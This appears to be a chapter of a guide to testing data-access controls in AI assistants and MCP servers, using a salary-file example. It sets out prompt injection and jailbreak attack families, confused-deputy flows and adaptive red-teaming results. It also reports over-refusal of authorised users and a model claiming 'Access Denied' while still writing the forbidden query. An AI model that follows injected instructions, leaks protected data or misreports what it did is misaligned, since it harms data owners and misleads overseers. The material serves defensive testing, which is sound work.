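### The Model Context Protocol's rules as tests

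Testers can turn rules in the July 2026 revision of MCP into negative tests. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. If a server reached over the web supports it, the client sends an access token, a string that a login service issues to show what its holder may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from forwarding that token to the services behind it.

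Some servers also issue a handle, such as a job number, so a client can return to unfinished work. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity.

| Rule | Attempt | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Every web request carries a token | Make a valid call as Ben, then repeat it without the token | Error 401 |
| The server rejects expired tokens | Repeat a valid call after Ben's token expires | Error 401 |
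| The server accepts only tokens issued for it | Send the file server Ben's token for the calendar server | Rejection |
| The token covers the operation | Try to copy a permitted file with a read-only token | Error 403 and no copy |
| The server does not forward the client's token | Put a recorder in place of the document store and search for Ben's token | The token is absent |
| A handle does not prove identity | Ana starts an export and Ben sends its job number | Rejection |
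| The tool named in the request's header matches the one in its body | Name the search tool in the header and the file tool in the body | Rejection |
| Shared caches do not store private results | Ana reads the salary file through a shared gateway, then Ben sends the same request | Ben does not receive her result |

The header rule matters because a gateway may read only the header when deciding whether to let a request through. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that the server must reject a request if the two names differ. The protocol lets servers mark results "public" or "private", so the cache test should also check how the server marked Ana's result. If it was marked public, a cache that follows the rules could give Ben her salary data. Each attempt needs a matching valid request that succeeds.

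The ban on forwarding tokens rules out an obvious fix for the file tool, passing Ben's token straight to the document store. The server has to use a separate token issued for the store, which could represent Ben or belong to the service account that reads everything. A server could therefore pass every test in the table and still give Ben the salaries. The specification requires servers to take all necessary steps to keep data from unauthorised parties, but leaves developers to work out which steps.

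The most important MCP test for this example is therefore a request that is valid except that the user may not access the file. Ben sends a current token, issued for the right server and valid for reading files, and asks for file 4471. *Security Best Practices* lists relying only on the token's scope as a common mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, likewise advises servers to check ownership against the caller's identity on every call.

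MCP's guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack on servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one shared client identity. Ana approves the connection once, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent. An attacker then registers a new client and sends her a link. If she clicks it, the outside service reads the cookie and skips its consent page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access in her name. To check for this, the tester registers a second client, opens such a link in Ana's browser, and confirms that a consent page names the new client before any code is sent.

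Testers should record which revision of the MCP specification each server follows. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* reports a Fudan University preprint that found 7,973 servers reachable from the internet, of which 3,233 (about 41%) had no authentication and exposed their tools to anyone. These figures may not represent servers inside company networks.

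### Running the tests safely

Tool tests can do damage because a successful attack may send an email, change permissions or delete a file. Testers therefore need an isolated copy of the application as well as invented data. A copied configuration often includes working credentials for the live document store or mail server, so testers have to replace every credential before the first run.

The copy also needs a closed network. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Before testing, the team should try to connect from every part of the system, including the tools and any code they run, to an outside server it controls, and confirm that every attempt fails. Invented web addresses should end in `.test`, a suffix reserved for testing, so a mistake in the network settings does not send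 an attack to a real company.

If the test network blocks all outgoing traffic, a tester may conclude that the application refused to send an email when in fact the network stopped it. The closed network should therefore contain stand-ins for the mail server and outside websites that accept and record whatever arrives. Testers should confirm that Ana can send a harmless message to the stand-in before they rely on an empty log from Ben's attempt.

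## Repeated attempts through the prompt

Only an instruction to the model stops Ben from seeing the £132,500 canary in the chat archive. The model followed that instruction in the one run the testers made. To find out how often it follows the instruction, the testers have to ask the live model many times, as they would for any behavioural fix.

With an enforced fix, such as Uppala's proxy, counting the model's refusals does not strengthen the guarantee. Trials with the model are still useful for finding paths that nobody listed. A model with a dozen tools may answer the same question in different ways, and on the fortieth attempt it might call an old reporting tool that everyone had forgotten.

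### Kinds of attempt

The attempts should go well beyond Ben's original question. Most belong to one or more of these families:

- a plain request, of the sort a colleague might type with no wish to get round the rules
- claimed authority, where Ben says he is someone else or has somebody's approval
- rewording, where he asks for the same information as a ranking, a comparison or part of a story
- another language, in the question, the answer or both
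- many turns, where he approaches the figure gradually or keeps asking after a refusal
- several sessions, where he collects pieces in separate conversations or relies on saved memory
- injected content, where the instructions sit in something that Ana's assistant reads

A ten-turn conversation counts as one trial, because what the model writes in the sixth turn depends on the first five.

### Why one refusal says little

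A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token.

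Suppose that when Ben asks his question, the model has a 95% chance of opening with an apology and a 5% chance of opening with Maren's salary. If he asks 20 times, he has a 64% chance of seeing the salary at least once. A tester who set the temperature to 0 would get the apology every time and miss the problem. *GYROval* (2026) cites a related warning from Miller that lowering the temperature can bias an evaluation's results. The test should therefore use the same settings as the live assistant.

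Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies either. *GYROval* cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature 0. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch can slightly change the arithmetic results. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 replies were the same. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It is therefore most likely to matter when the model is nearly undecided between answering and refusing.

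Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals change. Four small open-weight models answered 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed between runs for 5–12% of the requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13–24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the judge's inconsistency. For one model, all five replies were identical in at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0.

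Newer models also vary between runs. When Thornton and colleagues repeated their document-labelling request, access decisions changed even for OpenAI models, which they ran at temperature 0 where the service allowed it. Developers can't do this with Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which don't accept temperature settings. Taking a majority vote over five runs didn't reliably help. For Sonnet 5, the majority-vote labels wrongly permitted 66 accesses, more than the labels from any single run.

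Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because the majority label from three runs matches the majority from all 20 about 95% of the time. The majority label is the wrong measure for a negative-access test, because even one disclosure is a failure. If a prompt obtains the salary in 3 runs out of 20, the majority label is "refusal" even though Ben has obtained the salary. Three runs of that prompt would all fail to reveal the salary about 60% of the time.

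### What a clean set of trials shows

Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen attempt obtains the salary. If the attempts are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

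| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The single refusal from the chat archive is therefore compatible with a leak rate as high as 95%. After 300 clean trials, the upper limit falls to about 1%. At a leak rate of 1%, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is still $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, and a curious employee could make that many attempts in an afternoon. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

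The 95% describes the test's reliability. If the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 trials would come back clean at most about 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely various rates seemed before the test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in further calculations can backfire, even when the aim is to be cautious. Suppose staff ask the archive 10,000 questions about pay each month. Multiplying by the 1% limit gives 100 leaks a month, which is a pessimistic figure that the test couldn't rule out rather than a forecast. A company that ranked two fixes by their limits might also just pick the one it had tested more.

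The limit assumes that the oracle detects every leak. If it misses half of them, the limit roughly doubles. The prompts must also be new to the developers. Suppose prompt 180 leaks, the developers reword the instruction, and none of the 300 prompts then leaks. They have adjusted the fix to suit those prompts, so they need a new set to estimate the leak rate.

### When trials are not independent

Running 30 prompts ten times each also makes 300 trials, but the trials are not independent. Suppose 5% of all possible wordings leak every time and the rest never do. Running one wording ten times then reveals no more than running it once. The chance that 30 randomly chosen wordings are all harmless is $0.95^{30} \approx 21\%$, so the test would miss the problem about one time in five. With 300 different wordings, it would miss it about once in five million.

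The cautious approach is to count prompts instead of runs. With $n = 30$, the upper limit is 9.5% for the share of wordings that would leak at least once in ten runs.

Real models fall somewhere between complete dependence and complete independence. In Larsen's data, one model received the same label in all 20 runs for 68% of the requests. Across the four models, the full answers all came from 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of clustering:

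$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. For 30 prompts run ten times each, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 55 effective trials and a limit of roughly 5%. Because $\rho$ cannot be estimated from a test with no leaks, counting prompts is safer.

Results from different prompts can also depend on one another. If a tester writes three prompts and asks a model for a hundred paraphrases of each, the 300 paraphrases may all succeed or fail for the same three reasons. Thornton and colleagues' 2,520 access decisions come from only 105 documents, so one wrong label can change several decisions. A single public document accounts for 24 of the 259 decisions that should grant access.

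With a budget of 300 runs, 300 separately written prompts give the tightest limit on the average leak rate. Repeating a single prompt instead shows whether that prompt leaks occasionally.

### Which prompts the limit covers

Even 300 independent prompts support a claim only about the kind of prompts the testers sampled. If all of them are English questions about pay, the result doesn't cover questions in Polish or ten-turn conversations.

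Splitting the 300 trials evenly among the seven families leaves about 43 for each, so the limit for any one family is nearly 7%. The overall limit of 1% applies to an average across the families, weighted by the proportions the testers chose. Ben can put all his attempts into the weakest family, and an attacker who searches for the worst prompt isn't sampling at random.

To represent ordinary use, the testers can sample real questions from the assistant's logs after removing personal details. They have no equivalent source for deliberate attacks, so they should report the number of trials and leaks separately for each family.

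### Models asked to enforce permissions

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models access rules for databases and measured how well the models followed them. For each database in two public collections, Spider and BIRD, they defined four roles, ranging from full access to access to a few harmless tables. A program used the rules to determine which questions should be answered for each role. The model then received a question, a role and that role's permissions, and had to either write a database query or refuse.

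In a two-step version, one model wrote the query and GPT-4o-mini checked it against the permissions. The table shows the results on Spider for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Forbidden questions allowed, one step | Forbidden questions allowed, two steps | Mistaken refusals as a share of all refusals, one step | Mistaken refusals as a share of all refusals, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
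| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 16% | 36% | 9% |

These were ordinary questions, with no attempt to trick the model. The second step led three of the four models to allow fewer forbidden questions. DeepSeek-R1 allowed more, although fewer of its refusals were mistaken.

Klisura and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples from Spider. The model then allowed only 7% of forbidden questions on separate Spider questions, but 19% on BIRD, where 44% of its refusals were mistaken. A company that trained a model on its own access rules and tested it only on similar questions could likewise overestimate how well it handles other questions. Models also did worse with longer policies. The two-step GPT-4o-mini version's F1 score for refusals fell from 0.90 with short policies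 to 0.69 with long ones.

Mistral 7B sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway. An oracle that checked only for the refusal phrase would have counted this as a pass.

The experiment used older and mostly small models at temperature 0, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Even a forbidden query would not leak data if the database applied Ben's permissions, because the database would reject it. This is why an enforced check behind the model is so useful.

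In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models, including much newer ones, in a situation closer to Ben's. The model guards a resource such as a salary database, and its instructions list who may see the contents. Several simulated users talk to it for up to ten rounds. Those without access ask plainly, falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role.

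The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users for whom the evaluators recorded no violation. The utility score is the share of authorised users who received the content they asked for.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 scored 100 for privacy but failed nearly four in ten authorised users. An assistant that refused everybody would get the same privacy score, so the testers need to count how often the archive refuses Ana as well as Ben. If it refuses Ana 40% of the time, finding no leaks to Ben is weak evidence that the model can tell the two apart. HR staff might also start copying salaries to places where they are easier to retrieve, giving Ben new ways to reach them.

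Thornton and colleagues found a similar pattern in document labels. GPT-5.4's labels wrongly allowed 9 accesses, the fewest of any configuration, but wrongly blocked 100, the most. However, GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both of Yang and colleagues' measures, so heavy over-refusal isn't inevitable.

A privacy score can also make leaks look rarer than they are, because it averages over users. In a separate analysis of the final turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a privacy score of 77.8, but 36% of the conversations included an unauthorised disclosure. Since one leak fails a negative-access test, the share of conversations with a leak is more useful.

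Long conversations were riskier for several models. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed nearly all of its failures. The style of attack made less difference, although the attacks were fairly simple. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused access to a protected store. After the user invented a reason, it revealed a secret from the store while still saying that access was prohibited.

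A follow-up experiment gives the most useful result for planning a test. GPT-5.2 had leaked nothing in 216 group conversations, which would put the upper limit on its leak rate at about 1.4% if the conversations were independent. Yang and colleagues then reran the same scenarios with only the attacker and the model, and it leaked in 32% of them. It also served over 99% of authorised users when they were alone, up from 60% in groups. The earlier result was correct for group conversations but would have been badly misleading for Ben, who normally talks to the assistant alone.

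The effect was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose privacy score rose from 78 to 90 when the other users were absent. If the company plans to add the assistant to group chats, the testers should run the test both with and without other users present.

### Forecasting rare leaks

A few hundred trials may miss a failure that could appear when staff send the assistant hundreds of thousands of questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate the risk at that scale from a much smaller test.

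They start with a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single run of that prompt produces the unwanted output. If prompts $1$ to $n$ have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ and each runs once, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For example, 10,000 questions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking carry a 63% chance of at least one leak.

The method measures the elicitation probability of every test prompt and looks at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows. It first converts each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

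$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger $n$.

Suppose testers try 1,000 wordings on the chat archive. One wording in 100 leaks at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst of the 1,000 leaks 1% of the time. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of wordings multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, here two-thirds (from 6.9 to 4.6). The worst of 10,000 wordings would leak about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. Running each of the original 1,000 wordings once would probably have shown no leaks.

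Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. That margin is wide, since with a factor of ten either way, a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

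Most of those forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

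The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's answers, but Ben may well change his approach after a refusal. It also assumes that the ten highest scores represent the rest of the tail, and a different sample of prompts could produce a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

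Another difficulty is the number of runs needed. A wording that leaks 0.1% of the time will usually not leak in 100 runs, so measuring its leak rate takes thousands. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to have the highest leak rates.

If the model's provider gives access to token probabilities, testers can use a canary to calculate how likely the model is to write "£132,500" at a particular point in its reply, without waiting for it to happen. The calculation leaves out "about 130k" and every other way of giving the salary away, so the real risk is higher than the calculated one.

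## Attackers who adapt to the fix

Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets the chat archive to reveal Maren's salary, and that wording works every time. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a leak rate of 0.1%. But once Ben finds the wording, or a colleague sends it to him, he can get the salary whenever he likes.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the fix works and changes the attack to suit, within some budget of attempts, time and money. For example, if the assistant declines to name individual salaries, the attacker can ask about pay bands, and if it answers, ask for narrower bands. Testers who use a fixed set of prompts can't adjust to the replies in this way, because they write every prompt before the test begins.

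### Success within k attempts

To measure what such an attacker can do, testers run campaigns. In each campaign, one attacker pursues one target on a freshly restored system, and stops at the first leak or after a fixed number of attempts. If $T_i$ is the attempt on which campaign $i$ first succeeds, the share of $N$ campaigns that succeed within $k$ attempts is

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : T_i \le k\}$$

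If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, $S(k)$, the share of attacks that succeed within $k$ attempts, would be about $1-(1-p)^k$. Real results differ because attackers learn, which raises $S(k)$, and because some targets are harder than others, which lowers it when $k$ is large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. With $p$ at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The shortfall at 100 suggests that some targets were much harder to break than others.

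A campaign counts as one trial, just as a ten-turn conversation does, so 200 clean attempts by one attacker don't support the 1.5% upper limit that 200 independent trials would.

### How much adapting adds

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes an experiment on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents did office tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, where some of the text they read contained malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other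 environments, so they didn't only exploit peculiarities of the workplace tasks.

The same thing happens to published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of them, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. All 12 were behavioural fixes that relied on instructions, training, filter models or a hidden check on how the model behaves. For each one, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, from automated searches to a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

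Two defences that relied on how developers arrange and label the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. A model trained to resist injected instructions let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The automated search got past three of the four filter models more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. In that test the attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which Ben normally couldn't see.

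The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a well-resourced attacker, so their rates show that someone can break these defences but don't measure how likely an ordinary employee is to do it in an afternoon.

### How much persistence adds

Repeating an attack can help even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. CAISI tried each attack 25 times across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. CAISI advises reporting each task separately, because an average can hide a rare success with serious consequences.

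In a much larger experiment in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, which covered 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical assistant that must not disclose another patient's records. Participants saw the agents' replies as they worked. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and only about 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded, but every model broke each targeted rule at least once.

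The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per rule, models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, and with ten queries most models broke nearly all of them. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with many prompts that have already worked. Ben could be such an attacker if working prompts circulate among his colleagues or online.

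In the same competition, attempts to extract confidential information succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when the attacker talked to the agent directly, and in 29.8% when the instructions were in something the agent read. If the salary assistant behaved similarly, Ben's hidden instruction on a project page would be more likely to work than his own questions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to attack 13 newer models in a later competition. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and hid this from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts, but attacks still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and attacks on it succeeded in all 37 scenarios.

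For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. They could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. However, they had to succeed in a single turn, without following up on the agent's reply.

Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker asks follow-up questions. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models with both single prompts and longer conversations. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts, so a tester can't estimate the conversation rate by multiplying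 the single-prompt rate by a standard factor.

### Have the rates fallen?

For some models, attackers now succeed far less often. The table shows results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned before responding.

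| Setting and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Model | Broken without added safeguards | Broken with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, automated attacker that adapts | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, automated attacker that adapts | 200 | Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use, professional red-teamers' attacks | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
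| Browser use, professional red-teamers' attacks | 10 | Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser use, professional red-teamers' attacks | 10 | Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the computer-use tests, the safeguard was a set of detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions. The browser tests added a second model that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Results were worse for the earlier Opus 4.6, released in February. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic may have used a similar set of tests.

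Not all developers' models have improved at the same pace. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card's results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, almost the same as the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

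OpenAI has a much lower figure for Sol from a different test. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and it beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set. Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The two figures for Sol cover different kinds of attack, and the lower one also calls for caution because OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models since GPT-5.3, so Sol had already learned from the attacker that tested it.

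The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a result in which no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but that result depends on added safeguards and an attacker with ten attempts. A related safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let through no attacks in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios run ten times each. But a researcher then succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of targeted attempts, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

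### What the remaining rate means for one file

In the computer-use tests, 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 (0.54%) succeeded without added safeguards. All 15 were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. An attacker may get nothing in 200 attempts if the salary file resembles the other 13 scenarios, but about one attempt in 13 will work if it resembles the one where attacks succeeded. The company can't tell from the average which case it is in. With only 14 scenarios tested, the true share of scenarios that an attacker could break might be as high as 30%.

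The uncertainty grows with the number of attackers. Suppose 100 engineers each make 15 attempts on the same file, and the success rate within 15 attempts is 2%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets the file is $1-0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$. But the benchmark result is also compatible with every engineer being able to get the same 2% of files and none of the rest, in which case the probability stays at 2%.

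A good score in one setting may not carry over to another either. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers beat Mythos 5 only 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts, but they succeeded in 71 of 129 browser scenarios within ten attempts when the model had no added safeguards. The salary assistant is another setting, with its own instructions and tools. These 2026 benchmarks mostly test indirect prompt injection, which here would mean Ben planting text for Ana's assistant to read. They provide little evidence of how the chat archive responds when Ben asks the questions himself, so the company has to measure that on its own system.

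### Should access depend on the model's choice?

Behavioural fixes are most useful where no clear permission rule exists. Suppose Ana, who is allowed to read the salary file and send messages, asks the assistant to draft a message to all staff explaining why the pay budget rose. If the draft says that one senior hire in facilities accounts for most of the increase, readers could work out roughly what Maren earns. It would be hard to write an access rule that blocks this sentence but still lets Ana send her message. A model can judge whether a draft reveals too much, although it sometimes makes mistakes.

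These fixes also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. With no safeguards in the computer-use tests, the attacker needed about 14 attempts per success against Opus 4.8 and about 187 against Opus 5. The increase matters if each attempt takes time or risks detection. To attack through a project page, Ben has to wait for Ana to open it, and every failure gives her or the security team another chance to notice. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter model they tested, but accept that such models are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But if Ben can send the archive 187 questions from a script overnight and nobody checks the logs, needing more attempts hardly protects the file.

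The opposing view is that access should never depend on what the model decides. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues for this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

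He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He thinks that marking untrusted text or training the model to ignore instructions in it can make attacks harder, but that some risk will remain. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

OWASP's 2026 list similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media reports that OWASP also says hidden context, such as developers' instructions, should not be the only control for authorization. The chat archive's instruction not to discuss pay outside HR is a control of this kind.

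Recorded incidents don't settle how serious the danger is. Prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten on incident count alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean examples reach public databases. That is plausible, but a low count is also consistent with practitioners overestimating the risk.

The disagreement matters less for the salary file because there is a clear rule that only HR may read it. The developers should extend the permission filter to the chat archive, and they can keep the instruction as a second layer. Ana's draft to all staff still needs a judgement about its content, which a filter model or a human reviewer can help make.

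The hidden instruction on Ben's project page falls between the two. David C mentions a principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After Ana's assistant read Ben's page, it would no longer be able to open the salary file, whatever instructions the page contained. Ana couldn't ask for a summary of the project and its pay costs in the same session, but the protection would no longer depend on the model recognising an attack.

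### Running an adaptive test

The testers should know how the fix works, including the exact wording of any instruction. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence that runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the results. Their automated search beat it 76% of the time without information about the second run, and 95% of the time with it. An engineer like Ben might learn the wording of the instruction, for example from the company's code repository. Testers who don't know it may use most of their effort working it out.

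They should also record what feedback they had. If they can read the retrieval trace or a filter's confidence score, they will probably find weaknesses faster than Ben could. That helps repair the fix, but their success rate doesn't show how often an employee who sees only the replies would succeed.

The team has to set the budget before the first attempt, including the number of campaigns, the attempts in each and the testers' time. Otherwise a manager under pressure to release could stop the test while the score is still zero. A hundred attempts per campaign might represent a curious employee, while an automated attack could need thousands. Using both people and automated search is sensible because people did better in Nasr and colleagues' comparison, but GPT-Red beat the human red-teamers in OpenAI's.

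A count of successful attacks can make testing look more thorough than it was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data but still found a group of 63 attacks that differed only slightly and worked in 21 scenarios. If 63 versions of one question make the archive leak, the testers should report one weakness and use the remaining budget to look for others.

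Testers need to withhold some attacks from the developers until the developers have finished repairing the fix. If the testers find 11 successful attacks of different kinds, they might show the developers six and withhold five. If the repaired archive blocks the six but still leaks to some of the five, the developers have probably tuned the instruction to the examples they saw. Even if all 11 fail, the testers need to run new campaigns, because an attacker will adapt to the repaired version too. After those campaigns, they can give the developers the other five.

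The results should show success at several budgets. Suppose the testers run 40 campaigns against the archive, each with up to 100 attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Campaigns that obtained the salary | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| 100 | 11 of 40 | 28% |

Because successful campaigns stop early, the testers might make about 3,400 attempts in total. They could truthfully report that 0.3% of attempts succeeded, even though more than a quarter of the attackers got the salary.

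## Fixes that passed their checks and were incomplete

A fix that stops every attack its developers have seen may still fail against a new one. Researchers have measured this mostly in ordinary software, where an exploit usually either works or doesn't. They can patch each flaw in a known set and then attack the patched programs again.

### Patches that stopped only the reported exploit

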